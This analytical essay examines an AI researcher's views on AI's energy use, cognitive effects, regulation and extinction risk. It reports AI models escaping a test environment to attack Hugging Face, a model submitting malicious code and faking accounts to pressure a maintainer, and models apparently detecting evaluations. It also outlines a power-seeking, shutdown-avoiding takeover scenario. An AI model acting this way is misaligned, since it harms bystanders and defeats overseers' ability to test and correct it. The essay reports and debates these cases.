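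Calling AI's electricity use "unsustainable" is a stronger claim than calling it "large". Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Electricity use should grow more slowly, because newer chips do more computation per watt, but it is still likely to grow fast. Gadepally thinks that users of AI could cut its consumption by up to 30% without losing performance, but at the present rate of growth, consumption would return to its previous level within a few months. He also expects smaller, specialised systems to dominate the industry. López de Mántaras wants something similar, although Gadepally's reasons are cost and hardware limits.

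### Who gains

Whether AI's energy use is worthwhile depends on what people get from it. El Español's *Entre el apocalipsis y la cornucopia digital* (2026) mentions an MIT study in which 95% of companies' generative AI projects showed no measurable economic return. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, is somewhat more positive, with 37% of companies reporting some effect of AI on operating profit, but that share had not risen despite another year of better models. López de Mántaras's doubts about who benefits look reasonable for ordinary businesses, though an early project can be useful before its benefits show up in the accounts.

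The situation is different inside the AI companies. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which few other employers would pay.

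A technology whose success rate doubles in seven months is not at a dead end in the ordinary sense. López de Mántaras could answer that it still does not lead to anything close to understanding, which is what interests him as a scientist. That would not be a reason for companies to stop using it.

### The effect on people's thinking

López de Mántaras said in the Galician interview that "writing is thinking" and that people who delegate their writing to ChatGPT delegate their ability to think. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, similarly warned of "cognitive sedentarism" in Telos' *Debemos reaccionar con una segunda era de la Ilustración*. Yet Hernández-Orallo considers the new tools general, which López de Mántaras denies.

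López de Mántaras added that studies already show the impact on students. The one closest to his claim is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues (2025). They asked 54 people to write short essays over three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third neither, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

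This supports "writing is thinking" fairly well, since the people who delegated the writing engaged less with what they wrote. It is much weaker evidence that they lost an ability. In a fourth session, former ChatGPT users wrote without help and still showed weaker connectivity than people who had practised unaided, but only 18 participants returned.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some classes used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some had no AI. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48%, but when those students later sat an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than students who had practised without AI. The version with hints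 raised practice scores by 127%, and exam results were about the same as without AI.

The evidence supports López de Mántaras, at least over a few weeks and for students who let the machine give them the answers. But the harm largely disappeared when the same model gave hints, so the problem is more how people design and use these tools than generative AI itself.

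## Extinction warnings, present harms and regulation

At the end of his 2018 essay for *Mètode*, López de Mántaras argued that a machine's intelligence, however sophisticated, will be alien to human values and needs because its body and upbringing differ from ours. People who fear human extinction also give this reason to worry about general AI. He thought it should make people consider ethical limits on AI's development. He also agreed with Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, that no machine should make completely autonomous decisions or give advice that requires wisdom.

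His other worry was ordinary software errors, which any program as complex as an AI system contains. He therefore wanted AI systems to explain their results, to help engineers correct mistakes and detect biased training data. For risky uses such as self-driving cars, he wanted ways to verify the software, and he described one in which a second AI system looks for weak points in the first. He noted that many experts were discussing regulation, but he put more weight on education. He wanted citizens to learn how to control these technologies from school onwards, and he wanted science and engineering students to study ethics.

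### The Barcelona Declaration and the pandemic years

He had already promoted a more formal set of remedies, the Barcelona Declaration. It resulted from a debate that he and Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, organised in March 2017 at CosmoCaixa, Barcelona's science museum. The declaration's six headings are prudence, reliability, accountability, responsibility, constrained autonomy and the human role. "Constrained autonomy" means that systems able to act in the world need clear rules about what they may do by themselves.

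When Barcelona Metròpolis asked López de Mántaras during the Covid-19 pandemic which principles AI should follow, he named caution first. He said developers should identify a system's biases before releasing it and be able to justify its decisions, and that employers should not replace people with machines for profit alone. His example was an American program that advised judges on parole and discriminated against African Americans because its training data was biased against them. He said one prisoner had won an appeal because nobody could explain the program's advice.

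He did not name the case, and the best-known one ended differently. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that a judge could consider a secret risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis. If people cannot count on winning an appeal, checking such programs before they are used matters more. López de Mántaras did not oppose the programs, but thought they should first pass something like the roadworthiness test for cars.

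In the same interview, he was hopeful about what AI could do for the public. He denied some news reports that it had detected Covid-19 better than human specialists. But he thought that a system with good data from medical centres and reliable social media accounts could detect unusual patterns, which experts could then confirm, gaining weeks before the next outbreak. He saw that this could turn into surveillance, so he preferred a design in which each person's phone keeps its own data and the owner decides whether to share it.

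He also expected fully self-driving cars to save thousands of lives, and he accepted that they would replace human drivers altogether. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier agreement with Weizenbaum, since such cars constantly make autonomous decisions. In practice, he seems to have judged each use except weapons by its benefits and risks.

In *AI*, an editorial for the Catalan magazine *IDEES* from late 2019 or soon after, López de Mántaras, Sierra and Almeda called it morally unacceptable to let a machine decide who lives and who dies. They considered the hypotheses behind superintelligence "extremely unlikely" but not impossible, and thought general AI was "really, really, far away". They were cautious about regulation in general, and asked only for a calm debate about whether AI needed any.

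### The briefing of September 2026

In the weeks before SMC España's briefing on 18 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra and announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and mathematicians accused the company of plagiarism. A former Anthropic employee, probably Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher there and at OpenAI, warned on X that AI could cause human extinction "before the end of the decade". El Plural's *El apocalíptico mensaje de un ex investigador de OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026) reports Coxon's warning that the race to build AI could outpace safety measures.

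Several chief executives then asked for slower development, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* ("frontier" models are the most capable ones). In the English version of SMC España's account, they call for a "halt", but the Spanish original uses the milder verb *frenar* ("to brake").

The account links these appeals to the open letter of March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not.

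López de Mántaras told the journalists that talk of extinction involved marketing, distraction and "an attempt to shirk responsibility". By marketing he meant the habit of describing models in human terms. Tercera Información's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* (2026), which reprints a report by the science news agency SINC, lists the harms he thought such talk distracts people from: discrimination, exploitation of workers, mass surveillance, environmental damage and the loss of cognitive skills. He also said that the image of a machine out of control shifts the blame from engineers and managers to the algorithm, making companies look like spectators of events for which they are legally responsible.

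He did not think slowing AI development was enough. He also wanted to redirect it from general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Claude towards systems that are more specific, transparent, robust and controllable. His example was AlphaFold, which he called the most impressive achievement of the last 10 or 15 years.

The proposal's argument about control is convincing. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins cannot attack a website, whereas a general agent with internet access can. But the harms he has warned about for longest come from specific systems. Facial recognition, parole scores and autonomous weapons each do one kind of task, and making AI more specific would not make them fairer or safer. It is also questionable to call AlphaFold "transparent", because it is a deep neural network, the kind of system whose opacity he criticised in 2020. His proposal would also have a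 drawback, since Alpöge used a general-purpose model, Claude, to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026.

Senén Barro, one of the other two speakers, said there was no basis at present for claiming that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk. But he thought AI had become capable and autonomous enough to justify worrying about cybersecurity and the lack of a framework to control it. He compared AI companies to carmakers who only increase engine power while governments neglect the roads, and he favoured slowing down frontier models. He said it was the companies that were getting out of hand, and complained that universities could no longer keep up with them for lack of public investment. Barro was more relaxed about language than López de Mántaras, and thought verbs such as "think" could be useful shorthand if nobody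 took them to imply consciousness.

Nuria Oliver, who directs the AI research centre ELLIS Alicante, considered the tools already dangerous. She said that, apart from people deliberately using them for cyberattacks, the hardest problem is that the tools can behave this way unpredictably.

### Who is liable when a model attacks

Oliver's remark had a recent precedent. In mid-July, two OpenAI models under test left their confined environment, went onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Teletica's *¿Quién responde cuando una inteligencia artificial actúa por su cuenta?* (2026). Tercera Información reports that the three experts at the briefing wanted such hacks to be called "cybercrimes" and developers to be held directly liable by law. It attributes both demands to the three as a group. The demand for liability fits what López de Mántaras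 said about responsibility, but the word "cybercrimes" may have been Barro's or Oliver's.

Calling it a crime is difficult for him in any case, because serious crimes usually require intent, and he told Barcelona Metròpolis that software has none. The criminal would therefore have to be the company or somebody in it, and a prosecutor would have to show that they intended the attack or recklessly ignored the danger. Civil liability is easier to establish. A court can order a company to pay for damage caused by carelessness, and for some dangerous activities the company is liable even if it was careful.

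López de Mántaras spoke as if the companies were already responsible in law. ABC Color's *¿Quién es responsable si una IA comete un ciberataque por iniciativa propia?* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is less sure and wants legislators to redefine the law. SMC España points out that the European Union's AI regulation does not explicitly mention agents. This gives Delangue some support, although a general rule can cover agents without naming them.

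### The case for the warnings

The argument that AI could cause human extinction may be sound even if a company has a motive for talking about it. It goes roughly like this. Companies are building agents that pursue goals for long periods with little supervision. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so the companies train these agents on an approximation. Having more money and computing power and not being switched off help with almost any goal, so a very capable agent might seek these things without being asked. If such agents became much better than people at hacking, persuasion and research, people might be unable to correct them, and humanity could die out as a side effect of whatever the agents were doing.

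Competition makes the problem worse because a company that stops to test its models loses ground to rivals that do not. This is a reason to ask everyone to slow down together. It also explains why an executive who sincerely believed in the danger might call for a general slowdown while continuing to develop AI.

The marketing explanation fits some of the people who give these warnings better than it fits others. An executive who says a product could end the world is also telling investors that it is powerful. Coxon no longer works for either company, so has less reason to advertise them.

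The argument is weakest in its last steps, which concern systems that nobody has built. It also gives no reason to expect extinction by 2030 in particular. One can accept Barro's view that we are not on the brink, and the judgement in *IDEES* that superintelligence is extremely unlikely but not impossible, and still think the risk deserves work now, just as people insure their houses against unlikely fires. López de Mántaras's main reason for calling superintelligence so unlikely was that machines lacked common sense, and that reason has weakened.

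### Whether danger requires understanding

According to Mayo (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*, the debate about extinction concerns agents, which act with less human supervision, not generative AI, which searches for and creates content. The two are less separate than this suggests, because language models drive most of today's agents. But the distinction shows why López de Mántaras's favourite criticism, that language models do not understand what they write, cannot settle the debate, since safety depends on what an agent does.

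His own examples support this. The household robot that cooks the cat is dangerous because it is capable but does not understand. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same story in a TED talk in April 2017, seven months before López de Mántaras told it to UOC, to show what can happen when a machine pursues a goal that people have stated incompletely. Russell's solution is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they ask first and let people switch them off. López de Mántaras told Barcelona Metròpolis that this proposal "touches on science fiction". He and Russell therefore agree about the robot's fault but disagree about whether machines will become powerful enough for it to threaten everyone.

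A test in July 2026 provides some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described it that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

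People who fear extinction can point out that the model did serious things nobody wanted, and that a plain warning did not stop it. López de Mántaras could reply that the testers had left internet access on and the cybersecurity safeguards off, so the incident began with human decisions. He could also call it another case of skill without comprehension, in which a model produces the right sentence about harm and then acts against it. But in that case the lack of comprehension makes the machine more dangerous, which is a reason to take extinction warnings more seriously. The incident does not show that a model could defeat a determined effort to stop it, which a threat to humanity's survival would require.

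### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Others share López de Mántaras's suspicion that extinction warnings are a distraction. *Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a study of Spanish digital media in the first year after ChatGPT's release, found a perception that some technology executives might be promoting concern about long-term existential risks for their own ends, drawing attention away from immediate risks and hindering regulation. It also found people playing down the risks and trying to discredit those who warned of them. These findings describe what people said in the media and do not show that readers stopped caring about other harms.

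Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

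This counts against López de Mántaras on public opinion. The experiments did not study ministers or newspaper editors, who have limited time and pages, so he could still be right about them. But the two kinds of worry often appear together. The 2023 letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might replace us.

### Whether warnings help companies escape blame

His claim about responsibility is the most interesting of the three he made at the briefing, because warnings can help a company avoid blame or make it easier to hold liable. A company that describes its product as uncontrollable may persuade people that nobody is to blame when something goes wrong, but it will find it hard to tell a court that it could not have foreseen the damage. Warnings also lead to demands for regulation, which have grown as researchers and executives have spoken out, according to MDZ Online's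 *Por qué hay preocupaciones de que la IA pueda amenazar*.

Anthropic's reaction to the July test illustrates both effects. In its assessment that October, the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It publicly admitted a serious fault in its product, as accountability requires. But "dishonesty" describes a person's failing, so a reader could blame Claude instead of the people who trained it. At the briefing, López de Mántaras advised making clear when such language is metaphorical. That would help here, and it would help more if companies also said who had made which decisions.

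### From educating engineers to breaking up companies

Over these years, his attention moved from faults in the machines to the conduct of the firms that make them, though his opposition to autonomous weapons hardly changed. In 2018 he wrote about programming errors and alien values. During the pandemic he talked mostly about bias, opacity and privacy, but he was already saying that the big technology companies' priority was to make a lot of money. By 2023 he was talking about the badly paid workers who label data, and by 2026 he was also talking about energy use and AI's effect on people's thinking.

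The remedies he proposed changed along with the harms. He first proposed education, ethics courses and better testing, and in *IDEES* he left open whether AI needed regulation at all. In 2026 he called for stricter rules in his lecture to the Catalan physics society, and for breaking up the big technology companies in the Galician interview. That is a reasonable response to what happened in between. Ethics courses for engineers do little if their employers decide what to build, and public researchers, as Barro said, can no longer follow what those employers are doing.

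Breaking up the companies would probably reduce their power over customers and governments. People who worry about extinction might also see it as harmful, since it could leave more firms racing one another, each with less money for safety. López de Mántaras's older idea of a roadworthiness test for algorithms should appeal to both sides, because inspectors could check a parole program for bias and an agent for a tendency to attack websites. The test would be harder to carry out now than when he suggested it. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often mentioned being tested, so a good result might mean only that the model had detected the inspection. Volkswagen's engineers exploited the same weakness when they programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it.
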